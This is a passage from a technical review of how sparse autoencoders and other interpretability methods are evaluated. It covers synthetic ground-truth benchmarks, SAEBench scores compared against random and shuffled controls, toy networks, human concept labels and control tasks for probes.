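3. It gives the remaining features random strengths, and makes children stronger when their parents are stronger.
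4. It multiplies each direction by its strength and adds up the results, along with a constant vector.

On average, 34 features are active at a time. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think SAEs for language models always have fewer latents than the model has features.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of SAE with 15 to 45 active latents. Matryoshka SAEs had the best GT-F1, about 0.88, and the best GT-MCC, although they reconstructed the activations poorly. More active latents raised recall and lowered precision. Linear classifiers given the true labels averaged an F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The activations therefore contained nearly all the information needed to detect these features, but the SAEs did not capture some of it.

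A GT-MCC of 1 is not a realistic target for an SAE this narrow. In the comments on a later post, *letting claude do autonomous research to improve saes* (2026), Chanin describes training a decoder with 4,096 latents on the true feature activity, so that it only had to learn the directions. Its GT-MCC was about 0.87, compared with 0.78 for the best SAE in the original study. A dictionary of 4,096 true directions would score 1, but training did not produce one even with perfect information about which features were active. With too few latents, an SAE can reduce its reconstruction error by mixing in the directions of features it has no room for.

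Matching Pursuit SAEs select the latent that best fits the activation vector, subtract its contribution, and repeat the process with what is left. They reconstructed the activations best but had poor recovery scores. To find out why, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions, originally 768, from 256 to 1,536. Fewer dimensions mean more overlap between features. As overlap increased, the other SAEs explained less of the variance, while Matching Pursuit explained more even as its GT-MCC and GT-F1 fell.

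Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that Matching Pursuit exploits the overlap between feature directions. When directions are crowded together, some latent will usually point roughly towards the part of the activation not yet reconstructed, even if the corresponding feature is absent. Choosing that latent improves the reconstruction but gives a less accurate account of which features are active. Nobody could have shown this on a language model, because they would have needed a list of the true features and control over their overlap.

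Other researchers got a different ranking from the same benchmark. Korznikov and colleagues ran their four types of SAE on it and measured the average cosine between true features and their nearest latents:

| SAE, with a target of 20 active latents | Explained variance | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 |

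Matryoshka came last here, and ranking the designs by explained variance gives the same order as ranking them by recovery. Korznikov and colleagues rightly emphasize that recovery is low despite good reconstruction, but in this run the design with the best reconstruction also had the best recovery. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test plain TopK. They also used a different recovery measure and a training method adapted to Matryoshka SAEs, which may explain why their Matryoshka SAEs did better. Knowing the true features therefore doesn't settle which design is best, since the answer can depend on how carefully each one was trained.

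### What success and failure show

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their benchmark a lower-bound test. SAEs are built on the assumptions that features are directions and that activations are sparse sums of them. The benchmark's synthetic activations satisfy both by construction, so an SAE that fails on them is unlikely to work on a language model, and the failure can't be due to features not being directions.

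The argument is sound if the synthetic data are no harder than real data in other ways, which is doubtful for 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. A failure is also evidence only against the particular design and training method tested. In the post about Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, Chanin describes asking the model to improve the SAE's scores on SynthSAEBench. With occasional suggestions from Chanin, Claude raised GT-F1 from 0.88 to 0.97, about the level of the classifiers with access to the labels, and GT-MCC from 0.78 to 0.84. A commenter reported reaching an F1 of 0.989 with a different change. The earlier failures were evidently not due to a limit on SAEs in general.

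Success on synthetic data is harder to interpret, because it may not carry over to language models. One of Claude's main improvements refines the latents' values in several steps. At the setting used on the benchmark, it seemed to break on language models, and at gentler settings Chanin could not distinguish its effect from noise. Chanin suspects many of the gains came from overfitting to this one synthetic dataset, and plans to test on datasets with a range of properties.

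Chanin and Garriga-Alonso have some evidence that their results carry over to language models. Their benchmark reproduces several patterns already known from those models, including that Matryoshka SAEs recover features well but reconstruct activations poorly. But they knew these patterns when they designed the benchmark, so the agreement is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. They also acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly they are correlated, and that some features may not be straight directions. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) points out that recent theoretical work on when SAEs recover features also relies on specific assumptions about the data, and instead studies what dictionaries do when those assumptions fail.

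### A toy network that did something else

Researchers who generate synthetic activations know the planted features because they chose them. If they instead train a small network on a simple task, they know what it should output but can be wrong about how it computes that output.

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to apply the ReLU function to each of 100 inputs. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, and a neuron normally computes one such function. The network did better than it would have by handling 50 inputs perfectly and ignoring the rest, so it seemed to compute more functions than it had neurons. They used this network to test a method that splits a network's weights into components, and the method found a component for each of the 100 functions. They called the network's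 behavior "compressed computation" because they were not sure it was the same as computation in superposition, in which neurons can compute the functions jointly because few inputs are active at once.

Their caution was justified. The network stored its inputs along random directions that overlapped slightly, and a connection that bypassed the neurons carried these overlaps to the output. Each input therefore leaked into the outputs for other inputs, and the neurons could improve the result by correcting the leaks. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, showed that the neurons were in effect learning

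y = ReLU(x) + Mx

where the matrix M describes the corrections. With M set to zero, the network did no better on sparse inputs than the obvious strategy. Its advantage grew with the size of M, up to a point. A network trained with M also lost its advantage as soon as training continued without it.

The decomposition method gave the answer everyone expected, so its success was no sign that the presumed mechanism was wrong. Its components may still describe the network's weights accurately, but the experiment no longer supports the claim that the method can decompose a network that computes in superposition.

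In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) later repaired the example by removing the bypass connection and training the network to minimize the fourth power of its errors instead of the square. (Heimersheim also co-authored the two earlier papers.) With squared errors, an error of 1 on one output and 0 on another gives about the same loss as an error of 0.7 on both (1 against 0.98). With fourth powers, it gives about twice the loss (1 against 0.48). The new loss therefore favours handling all inputs moderately well, and the network did so for all 100.

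The researchers then found that each input activates its own set of five to seven neurons, and that each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 of these sets. The output layer identifies the input by which neurons are active. For every pair of inputs with sets of equal size, the researchers moved the activity produced by one input onto the other input's neurons, and the strongest output was always the one for the second input. Given the sets, a description with only three numbers produced a network whose loss was 1.13 times the original's, compared with about 28 times for the obvious strategy.

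Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plan to use the network as ground truth for testing decomposition methods. This ground truth is less certain than a list of planted directions because it depends on their reverse engineering, and they cannot yet fully explain the individual weights.

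## Feature scores that random dictionaries also reach

Researchers who train an SAE on a language model have no list of planted features to check it against. They instead score it on properties they expect a good dictionary to have, such as accurate reconstructions and latents that are easy to describe. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) collected eight such scores in *SAEBench*, now the standard benchmark, and ran it on more than 200 SAEs. Other researchers have computed similar scores for SAEs with random parts and for SAEs trained on language models with random weights, and several of the scores were almost as high as for ordinary SAEs.

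### What the scores measure

Explained variance, the reconstruction score from the previous section, is 1 minus the ratio of the SAE's average squared error to that of always guessing the average activation. A related score, loss recovered, measures how well the language model still predicts text when its activations are replaced with the SAE's reconstructions:

loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀)

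Here H_orig is the model's normal prediction loss, H* is the loss with the reconstructions, and H₀ is the loss with the activations set to zero. If these are 2.5, 2.9 and 10.5, the SAE recovers 95 percent of the loss. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an SAE with unlimited latents, only one active at a time, could reconstruct every activation vector perfectly without explaining anything. It would be a lookup table with one latent per vector.

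Automated interpretability, or autointerp, tests whether a short description fits a latent. One language model reads texts that activate the latent and writes the description. Another model, or a second copy of the same one, uses only the description to predict which texts in a new set activate the latent. The score is the accuracy of these predictions. SAEBench uses 14 texts per latent, of which four activate it and ten are random. A predictor that always answered no would score about 0.71, so that is the baseline rather than 0.5.

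Sparse probing tests whether a human concept has a latent of its own. For a concept such as "this text is in French", the experimenter finds the latent whose average activity differs most between texts with the concept and texts without it. The experimenter then trains a simple classifier to recognise the concept from that latent alone. SAEBench has 35 such tasks from five datasets and also reports results with two and five latents.

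Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier trained to recognise doctors from biased data, say biographies in which every doctor is a man and everyone else is a woman, so it can rely on gender. The experimenter then sets the N latents most associated with gender to zero and tests the classifier on a balanced set of biographies. SCR is the share of the accuracy gap between the biased classifier and an unbiased one that this closes. If the biased classifier is right 60 percent of the time, an unbiased one 95 percent, and the biased one 74 percent after the latents are set to zero, SCR is 14/35 = 0.4.

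Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses a separate classifier for each of several classes, such as four professions. The experimenter removes the N latents that matter most to one classifier and measures how much each classifier's accuracy drops. The TPP score is the targeted classifier's drop minus the average drop of the others, so it is high if the SAE keeps the professions in separate latents.

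SAEBench also includes RAVEL, a causal test of whether swapping latents can change one fact about an entity, such as the country Paris is in, without changing other facts about it.

Researchers use these scores to choose between training methods. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (2025) judges its method by the two reconstruction scores, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. The scores can conflict. The fine-tuning method in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) raised the probing and editing scores of some SAEs but lowered their SCR scores. We can't tell whether those SAEs improved without knowing which scores to trust.

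### Freezing parts of an SAE at random values

Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on language models under three restrictions:

- With a frozen decoder, every latent keeps a random direction, and the SAE learns only when each latent should be active.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.
- With a frozen encoder, the encoder's weights stay random, and the SAE learns only its activation thresholds and its decoder.

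They compared these controls with ordinary SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, using 73,728 latents with about 160 active at a time. In the main results, the controls scored 0.87 on autointerp (against 0.90 for ordinary SAEs), 0.69 on probing with one latent (against 0.72), and 0.73 on causal editing (against 0.72). They conclude that such scores are not enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

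Among the headline scores, the 0.69 comes from the frozen-decoder control and the 0.73 from the soft-frozen one. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs, averaged over three seeds. "Matched" directions are random but follow the overall spread of the model's activations, while "uniform" directions are equally likely to point anywhere.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
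|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder, matched | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen decoder, uniform | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No control matches the ordinary SAE on every score. Picking the best control for each score overstates how well any single random SAE does. Across two SAE designs and three model layers, the ordinary SAE did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on one-latent probing and in 20 of 30 on editing. Some of the remaining differences may also be real but too small to detect with three seeds each.

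The soft-frozen control invites a further objection, which is that it can still learn a lot. A cosine of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of 37 degrees. Suppose r is a latent's random starting direction and f is the direction of a true feature at right angles to it. The latent can then move to

d = 0.8 r + 0.6 f

and its cosine with f is 0.6. Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Even the closest of 73,728 random directions would only have a cosine of about 0.09 with f.

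Korznikov and colleagues argue that the control cannot find true features, because the chance that a given feature lies within the permitted range of any starting direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵. This rules out a close match between a latent and the feature, but a latent could still reach a cosine of 0.6 with it. When they raised the required cosine from 0.8 to 0.9 and then 0.95, the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.71 and 0.68. They take this as a sign that the score is largely insensitive to the constraint, and the drops are within the variation between seeds. But the score falls to 0.56 when the directions cannot move at all, so the control's success at editing seems to depend on what its directions learn.

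The strictly frozen decoder is more convincing on probing, where it scored 0.69. But its encoder was free to learn, and probing depends only on when latents are active, so the frozen encoder is the more relevant control. It scored 0.64. Karvonen and colleagues got 0.65 in the same layer by using the model's raw coordinates instead of latents. On this score, a fully trained SAE is only about 0.07 better than no SAE. The frozen encoder also did much worse on autointerp, where only about 30 percent of its latents scored above 0.7.

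Causal editing scores also need a baseline. The score averages how often an edit changes the intended fact and how often it leaves other facts alone, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. In the other two layers tested, one in Gemma and one in Llama-3-8B, ordinary SAEs scored between 0.51 and 0.53 and all the controls scored between 0.48 and 0.52. One control scored 0.485 even though it explained none of the variance and did no better than guessing on probing. The close scores in these layers probably mean that editing barely worked with any SAE.

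The controls are still useful because without them a reader might take a probing score of 0.72 as strong evidence. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three controls alongside any new SAE design and comparing the SAE with them on each score separately.

### A shuffled decoder

Chanin, a co-author of SAEBench, later audited six of its scores. One of them, added after the benchmark was published, is a larger version of sparse probing. It has 113 tasks and chooses the classifier's settings by cross-validation.

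Part of the audit tested two damaged versions of a published SAE for Gemma-2-2B. One version had a shuffled decoder, so each latent was active on the same texts as before but had another latent's direction. The other had random weights and an activation threshold that kept the number of active latents the same. The table shows their scores on a reduced version of the benchmark, with five latents for probing and ten for SCR and TPP.

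| SAE | Probing | Enlarged probing | Autointerp | SCR | TPP | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.858 | 0.881 | 0.790 | 0.208 | 0.046 | 0.697 |
| Shuffled decoder | 0.857 | 0.881 | 0.790 | −0.002 | 0.004 | 0.290 |
| Random weights | 0.744 | 0.745 | 0.694 | −0.002 | 0.002 | 0.291 |

Shuffling the decoder made no difference to probing or autointerp, because neither uses the decoder. An SAE can therefore have the wrong direction for nearly every latent and still score just as well on both. Someone who steered the model by adding a latent's direction to its activations would then be adding the wrong direction.

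The random SAE scored lower on everything, but Chanin warns that its 0.74 on probing could easily be mistaken for a weak but meaningful result. A predictor that always answers no could do about as well on autointerp as the random SAE, whose score of 0.69 also looks respectable.

### Noise, training and the truth

Chanin also tested whether the scores can rank SAEs that are all reasonably good. The audit first ran each score five times on one SAE, changing only the random seed. If s is the standard deviation of the five results, single runs on two SAEs have to differ by at least

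2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93 s

before the difference is significant at the 5 percent level. The factor 2.78 comes from the t-distribution and allows for the uncertainty in estimating s from five runs.

| Score | Average | s | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged probing, one latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Causal editing | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Autointerp | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
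| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.025 | 0.010 | about 0.04 |

TPP's smallest reliable difference is larger than its average, so a single run could not distinguish this SAE from one that scored zero. The table also shows that single runs of ordinary sparse probing cannot detect a gap as small as the 0.03 in the frozen decoder comparison (0.69 against 0.72). Random dictionaries may therefore seem to match trained ones partly because the score is imprecise.

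Next, Chanin scored four SAEs at intervals during training. Most scores rose, but TPP fell for all four SAEs when the test removed 50 or more latents, and SCR fell for both BatchTopK SAEs even at its standard setting of 10 latents. Chanin treats these drops as a clear fault in the two scores, assuming that training improves an SAE. That assumption is reasonable but not certain, because training also rewards feature absorption, so a score could in principle fall because an SAE was absorbing more features.

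Another set of SAEs compared four variants of Matryoshka training, each trained from three seeds. The variants differed in only one detail, which is closer to the choices researchers usually face. Only seven of 34 scores varied reliably with the variant: four basic measures, mostly of reconstruction, two versions of the enlarged probing suite, and causal editing. On SCR and TPP at their standard settings, and on ordinary one-latent probing, a different variant won for each seed. For any one score, picking winners at random would give three different winners 38 percent of the time. The scores' rankings of these SAEs were also barely correlated with one another (0.08 on average), although they were moderately correlated (0.44) for the four SAEs that differed more.

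A steady score can still measure the wrong thing. Reconstruction error was the steadiest score, but SAEs can reconstruct planted features well without finding them. To check the scores against ground truth, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on the synthetic activations of SynthSAEBench and built imitations of the probing, SCR and TPP tasks. A probing task might ask whether feature 1,347 is active, or whether features 17 and 1,098 are active together. Chanin could not test autointerp and causal editing this way because they need real text or a real language model.

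The table gives the rank correlation between each score and GT-MCC, which measures how closely an SAE's directions match the true ones. The SAEs had room for only 4,096 of the 16,384 features, presumably the most common ones. Tasks about the remaining features serve as a negative control, because a good score on these tasks should not depend on how well the SAE learned the features it had room for.

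| Score | Features the SAE has room for | Other features |
|---|---|---|
| Probing single features, 1 latent | +0.70 | +0.01 |
| Probing combinations, 16 latents | +0.87 | −0.22 |
| TPP, 10 latents | −0.03 | +0.42 |
| TPP, 500 latents | +0.60 | +0.71 |
| SCR, 10 latents | +0.65 | not tested |
| SCR, 100 latents | −0.15 | not tested |
| SCR, 500 latents | −0.64 | not tested |

Probing scores track SAE quality, as they should. TPP scores at the standard setting are unrelated to quality on the features that matter. SCR scores appear to track quality at 10 latents, but at 500 the better SAEs tend to score lower. Chanin built a perfect SAE, with 4,096 true directions and exact activations, and at the standard setting its SCR score was lower than those of 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

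### Why SCR and TPP fail

Removing a fixed number of latents probably explains much of SCR's behaviour. In a perfect dictionary, a feature such as gender takes up one latent. Removing that latent eliminates the bias, and removing another nine, or another 499, destroys information that the classifier uses. In a poor dictionary, gender is spread over many latents, so removing many of them helps more. This would also explain why SCR can fall as an SAE improves, if training gathers a concept into fewer latents.

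At TPP's standard setting, removing ten latents from a real SAE hardly damages any of the classifiers, so the score is close to zero and mostly noise. Removing more latents gives a larger score, but that score tracks quality at least as well on features the SAE has no room for as on features it has room for. Chanin suspects that TPP responds to how an SAE mixes features.

Both scores also rely on just two datasets and on classifiers whose training settings affect the result. When Chanin changed the training batch size for SCR's classifiers from 16 to 64, its correlation with GT-MCC fell from 0.79 to 0.54 on a set that included the perfect and damaged SAEs. Changing the synthetic data moved the correlation between +0.90 and −0.10, but each of those correlations comes from only five trained SAEs, so this result is weaker evidence than the size of the change suggests.

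Chanin recommends dropping SCR and TPP. Doing so weakens some earlier conclusions, including part of the case for Matryoshka SAEs, which did especially well on both scores in SAEBench. Matryoshka SAEs also led on feature absorption, sparse probing and causal editing, so other evidence still supports them. However, SCR and TPP were among the few scores that detected the shuffled decoder. Causal editing also detected it, and reconstruction error should too.

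The enlarged probing suite probably came out best because averaging over 113 varied tasks evens out the quirks of individual datasets, and cross-validation makes the result less dependent on one choice of classifier settings. But on an SAE for Llama 3.1 8B, one-latent results were as noisy with the large suite as with the small one. The synthetic tests also support sparse probing in general more than this particular set of tasks.

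Probing accuracy also saturates. With 16 latents, probes recognised single synthetic features with over 99 percent accuracy on almost every trained SAE, although the SAEs' GT-MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The classifier sets its own threshold for each latent, so a latent that is active too often reduces accuracy only slightly.

### Readable latents from random networks

Freezing part of an SAE tests whether the SAE has to learn its features, but not whether the language model has to have learned anything. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested the latter in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained ordinary TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of those models. Some versions had the weights from before training. Others had new random weights with the same average and spread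 as the trained ones, with or without the trained word vectors.

Another, harsher control kept the trained network but gave it a new random vector every time a token occurred, so even repeats of the same word had different vectors.

Autointerp scores did not clearly distinguish the trained networks from the random ones, especially in the larger models. The test gave a language model a text with some tokens marked and asked whether the marks matched a latent's description. SAEs from the harsher control scored close to chance, so the test can produce low scores. Explained variance was also often similar for trained and random networks. Loss recovered was not useful for the comparison, because a random network predicts text badly with or without the SAE.

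Heap and colleagues also trained SAEs on Pythia-1b with only twice as many latents as activation dimensions and four latents active at a time. These SAEs reconstructed the activations much worse than the standard ones, but their autointerp scores were about the same.

The measure that did show a difference was how widely a latent's activity spreads over the vocabulary. If p_t is the share of the activity that falls on token t, the entropy is

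H = − Σ p_t log₂ p_t

A latent's entropy over tokens is 0 if it is active only on the word "papers" and 3 bits if it is equally active on eight different words. Entropy rose from layer to layer in trained networks but stayed low in random ones, so most latents in the random networks responded to one token or a few.

The harsher control had the highest entropy, but its latents responded to many tokens with no describable pattern, so high entropy alone is not a sign of quality. In random networks, latents that were active on more tokens tended to fit their descriptions worse. Only trained networks had latents that were active on many different tokens and still fitted their descriptions well.

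One latent from a random network had a misleading label. The latent responded to the token "Christian", but the language model's label for it was proper nouns and words often related to religion or technology. Two of the three examples that activated it most strongly were about Hans Christian Andersen.

A random network can produce such latents because it gives each token a consistent vector and its layers do not erase the differences between tokens. Heap and colleagues illustrate this with the usual model of superposition. If the activations are x = Dz, where z lists the few features that are present and the columns of D are their directions, a layer with random weights W produces

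Wx = (WD)z

A random linear layer turns a sparse sum of features into a sparse sum of the same features along new directions, so an SAE may be able to find them again. Real layers are not purely linear, but small random networks with ReLU seemed to preserve this structure too. They also made unstructured noise easier to reconstruct sparsely, so random layers may add structure as well as preserve it. Heap and colleagues do not know which of these effects matters more in transformers.

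Two earlier studies did find clear differences between trained and random networks. One used single-layer transformers, which fits the larger gaps Heap and colleagues found in their smaller models. The other used models of chess games, where a concept such as a fork (one piece attacking two others) need not correspond to any single token, so a random network cannot easily produce a latent for it.

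A high autointerp score shows that a latent follows a describable pattern in the text. That pattern can come from word statistics, and a network with random weights can preserve it in its activations. The SAE's latents may accurately reflect how the random network responds to different words, but the network learned none of those responses. Latents that cover many words and still fit their descriptions are better evidence of learning, but only intervening on the network can show whether later layers use the feature.

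## Human concept labels as ground truth

People have labelled large numbers of pictures and texts, and researchers can compare parts of a trained network with labels such as "contains a dog" or "is in France". If a neuron or an SAE latent is active on the dog pictures and no others, "dog" is a good description of when it is active. Researchers can also start from a label and train a probe to predict it.

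A label describes the input, not what the network computes or uses. If every dog in a dataset wears a collar and nothing else does, a latent that detects collars matches the label "dog" perfectly. Even a latent that does detect dogs may have no influence on the output. Labels can rule out a description that fits a latent's activity badly, but a perfect fit doesn't show that the latent detects the labeled concept or that the network uses it.

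### Good scores for bad labels

The measure of fit also matters. Suppose a collection of 10,000 pictures includes 100 of dogs and 900 of other animals, and a neuron fires on all the dog pictures and no others. The table shows how four labels score for this neuron, including one that applies to no picture.

| Label | Pictures it applies to | Recall | Precision | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
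|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Animal | 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.18 |
| Poodle | 50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.995 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Empty label | 0 | 0.00 | undefined | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

Here the label is a prediction of the neuron's activity. Recall is the share of pictures the label applies to among those where the neuron fires, and precision is the share where the neuron fires among those the label applies to. (For GT-F1 the latent was the prediction, so precision and recall were swapped, which leaves F1 unchanged.) Balanced accuracy is the average of the label's accuracy on pictures where the neuron fires and its accuracy on pictures where it does not. For "animal" this is (1 + 9,000/9,900)/2 = 0.95.

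The empty label gets higher accuracy than "animal", because the neuron is inactive on 99 percent of the pictures. Recall is the same for "animal" and "dog", and precision is the same for "poodle" and "dog". Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, point out that perhaps the most common way to check a description measures only recall. In this check, researchers show people the inputs that activate a neuron most and ask whether the description fits. The label "animal" passes because all of those pictures show animals.

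### Deleting and adding labels

Oikarinen and colleagues turned these two errors into tests for metrics. Both tests start from the correct label for a neuron or other unit, or the best one available. The missing-labels test removes the label from a random half of the inputs that have it, which makes it too specific. The extra-labels test adds the label to random inputs until twice as many have it, which makes it too general. The metric's score should fall in both tests. To pass, it must fall by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90 percent of units, both among real units and among simulated ones that match their concept exactly.

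Of 18 metrics, five clearly passed: F1, correlation, cosine similarity, intersection over union (the number of inputs with both the label and activity, divided by the number with either) and AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve). Two gave borderline results and the rest failed. The table shows the percentage of real units, from vision and language models, on which some of the metrics detected the damage.

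| Metric | Missing labels | Extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7 | 0.0 |
| Precision | 45.7 | 99.8 |
| Accuracy | 23.8 | 70.4 |
| AUROC | 95.0 | 59.2 |
| F1 | 93.7 | 99.8 |
| Correlation | 99.4 | 99.9 |
| Correlation, on top and random inputs | 87.8 | 60.3 |

Most of the failures come from rare concepts. Extending the label "dog" to 100 random pictures without dogs lowers F1 from 1 to 0.67 but balanced accuracy only from 1 to 0.995. For a concept present in 10 of 10,000 pictures, adding 10 wrong pictures to the label also lowers F1 to 0.67, but balanced accuracy falls by only 0.0005, which is too little to count. SAE latents often activate this rarely by design.

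In the last row of the table, the description is tested on a mixture of strongly activating inputs and random ones, which is a popular way to save effort. If the sample is 25 of the dog pictures and 25 random pictures, the random half will contain about two animals other than dogs, so the precision of "animal" will be about 0.92, compared with 0.10 on the whole collection. Automated interpretability scores often rely on similar mixtures, so they may overrate general descriptions.

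Real mistakes are not random, but the results were essentially the same when Oikarinen and colleagues replaced the random extra labels with real broader categories. They also tried the metrics on units whose function is known, such as the final neurons of a classifier, each of which stands for one class. Each metric was graded on how well it scored the right label for each unit above the wrong ones, with 1 as a perfect result. Correlation did best at 0.88, while F1 reached 0.81, precision 0.80 and recall 0.67. Precision did almost as well as F1 even though it fails the missing-labels test, presumably because most of the wrong labels here were for unrelated classes, which are easier to reject than a related label such as "poodle".

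Oikarinen and colleagues treat passing the tests as necessary but not sufficient. Cosine similarity passes, for example, but adding a constant to all of a unit's activations changes it, though this doesn't change correlation. All the metrics they compare also concern only which inputs activate a unit. The unit's effect on the output needs a separate explanation, which they consider equally important but leave to other work.

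### Birds and everyday pictures

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used human labels to score whole SAEs. They trained four types of SAE on the activations of two vision models, CLIP and DINOv2. One set of labels covers 312 bird attributes, such as throat colour or bill shape. The other records which of 80 kinds of object appear in everyday photographs.

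Their simpler matching score finds the latent with the best F1 for each attribute and averages the results. This penalizes an SAE that splits an attribute between latents, so a second version can combine up to three. Suppose six pictures show a striped belly. Latent A is active on all six and on five others, latent B on three of the six only, and latent C on the remaining three only. A has the best F1 on its own (0.71, against 0.67 for B and C). The second version can choose its latents by F₀.₅, a relative of F1 that gives more weight to precision:

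F₀.₅ = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)

Here the latent is again the prediction, so precision is the share of the latent's pictures that show the attribute. B scores 0.83 and A scores 0.60. The procedure picks B, sets aside the three pictures B covers, and then picks C, which covers the rest. Together, B and C have an F1 of 1.

Searching through many latents and their combinations also produces good matches by chance. Klotz and colleagues found that the matching score of an untrained SAE rose steadily as its dictionary grew from 128 to 4,096 latents. So when they compare SAEs of different sizes, they subtract from each SAE's score the score of an untrained SAE of the same size.

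A match can also be due to something that merely accompanies the attribute, like the collars. To test for this, the researchers had an image generator change one attribute of a bird, for example from a plain breast to a spotted one, or remove one kind of object from a photograph. They then checked whether the matched latents switched on or off accordingly:

TAPAScore = (average change for the added attribute) − (average change for the removed attribute)

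A set of latents counts as active if any latent in it is active. The edits are imperfect, and in a blind check of 150 bird pairs that an automatic filter had accepted, people rejected 10.7 percent. For the everyday pictures, people checked every pair in the final set.

The controls were an untrained SAE and random activations. Klotz and colleagues also included three existing scores for comparison. FMS trains a predictor to relate latents to attributes, MS measures the similarity between images that activate a latent, and CKNNA measures whether images that are neighbours in the model's activations remain neighbours in the SAE's. The table shows which scores separated trained SAEs from both controls in tests with CLIP.

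| Score | Birds | Everyday pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Matching, one latent or up to three | yes | yes |
| TAPAScore | yes | yes |
| FMS | no | yes |
| MS | no | no |
| CKNNA | no | no |

CKNNA did fall for random activations, but it was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones. FMS and MS were designed for single latents, so averaging them over an SAE may not be fair. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), another paper on vision SAEs, found that standard interpretability metrics did not correlate with one another. The controls also leave the vision model unchanged. An SAE trained on an untrained vision model might also match some labels, as with the language models with random weights.

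Matching scores and TAPAScore can give conflicting results. On the bird pictures, the matching score of TopK SAEs kept rising up to 2,048 latents, while their TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. Across all the SAEs for everyday pictures, the matching score with up to three latents was almost uncorrelated with TAPAScore, and the score with one latent was negatively correlated with it. A good match to the labels therefore did not reliably predict whether a latent would respond when the labelled object disappeared. Even TAPAScore only shows that the picture influences the latent, not that the latent influences anything the vision model does.

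Some disagreements between latents and labels are due to the labels. One set of latents matched to "orange upperparts" responded to orange birds in general, and three of its four top pictures had orange underparts instead. One of the top pictures for "striped breast" was plainly mislabelled. In other cases the label is right but the latent represents something slightly different, such as tennis instead of "sports ball". *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports the same kind of mismatch for letters in words, where an SAE had learned roughly "the letter near the start". A low score against human labels is therefore weak evidence that a latent has no clear meaning, because the labels may not include the concept it represents.

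### Control tasks for probes

An untrained SAE is a control that keeps the labels but changes what they are compared with. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, instead kept the network's activations and replaced the labels with meaningless ones. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech. Their control task randomly assigns each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags, and the word keeps that tag in every sentence, so a probe can learn the task only by memorising each word's tag. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

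| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally good at the real task, but the second can learn almost any tags it is given, so its 97.3 percent accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also reverse a conclusion about the network. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because probes can identify individual words more easily from the first layer.

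Critics soon questioned the random tags. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task gives "love" only one tag, though the word can be a noun or a verb in English, and that this makes the task trivial and unlike language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that would count as the least selective of those compared, although other tests in the paper indicated the opposite. The paper explains this conflict by arguing that success on random tags need not come from the probe alone. Researchers still use adapted forms of the idea. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffles labels among activations from the same position in a model's written reasoning, so a probe gains nothing by recognising the position.

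### Changing one fact about a city

Muratore and Mathis (2026) point out in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* that even a selective probe for a property does not show that the network uses it. The RAVEL benchmark, mentioned in the previous section, combines labels with interventions to test whether the network uses the property.

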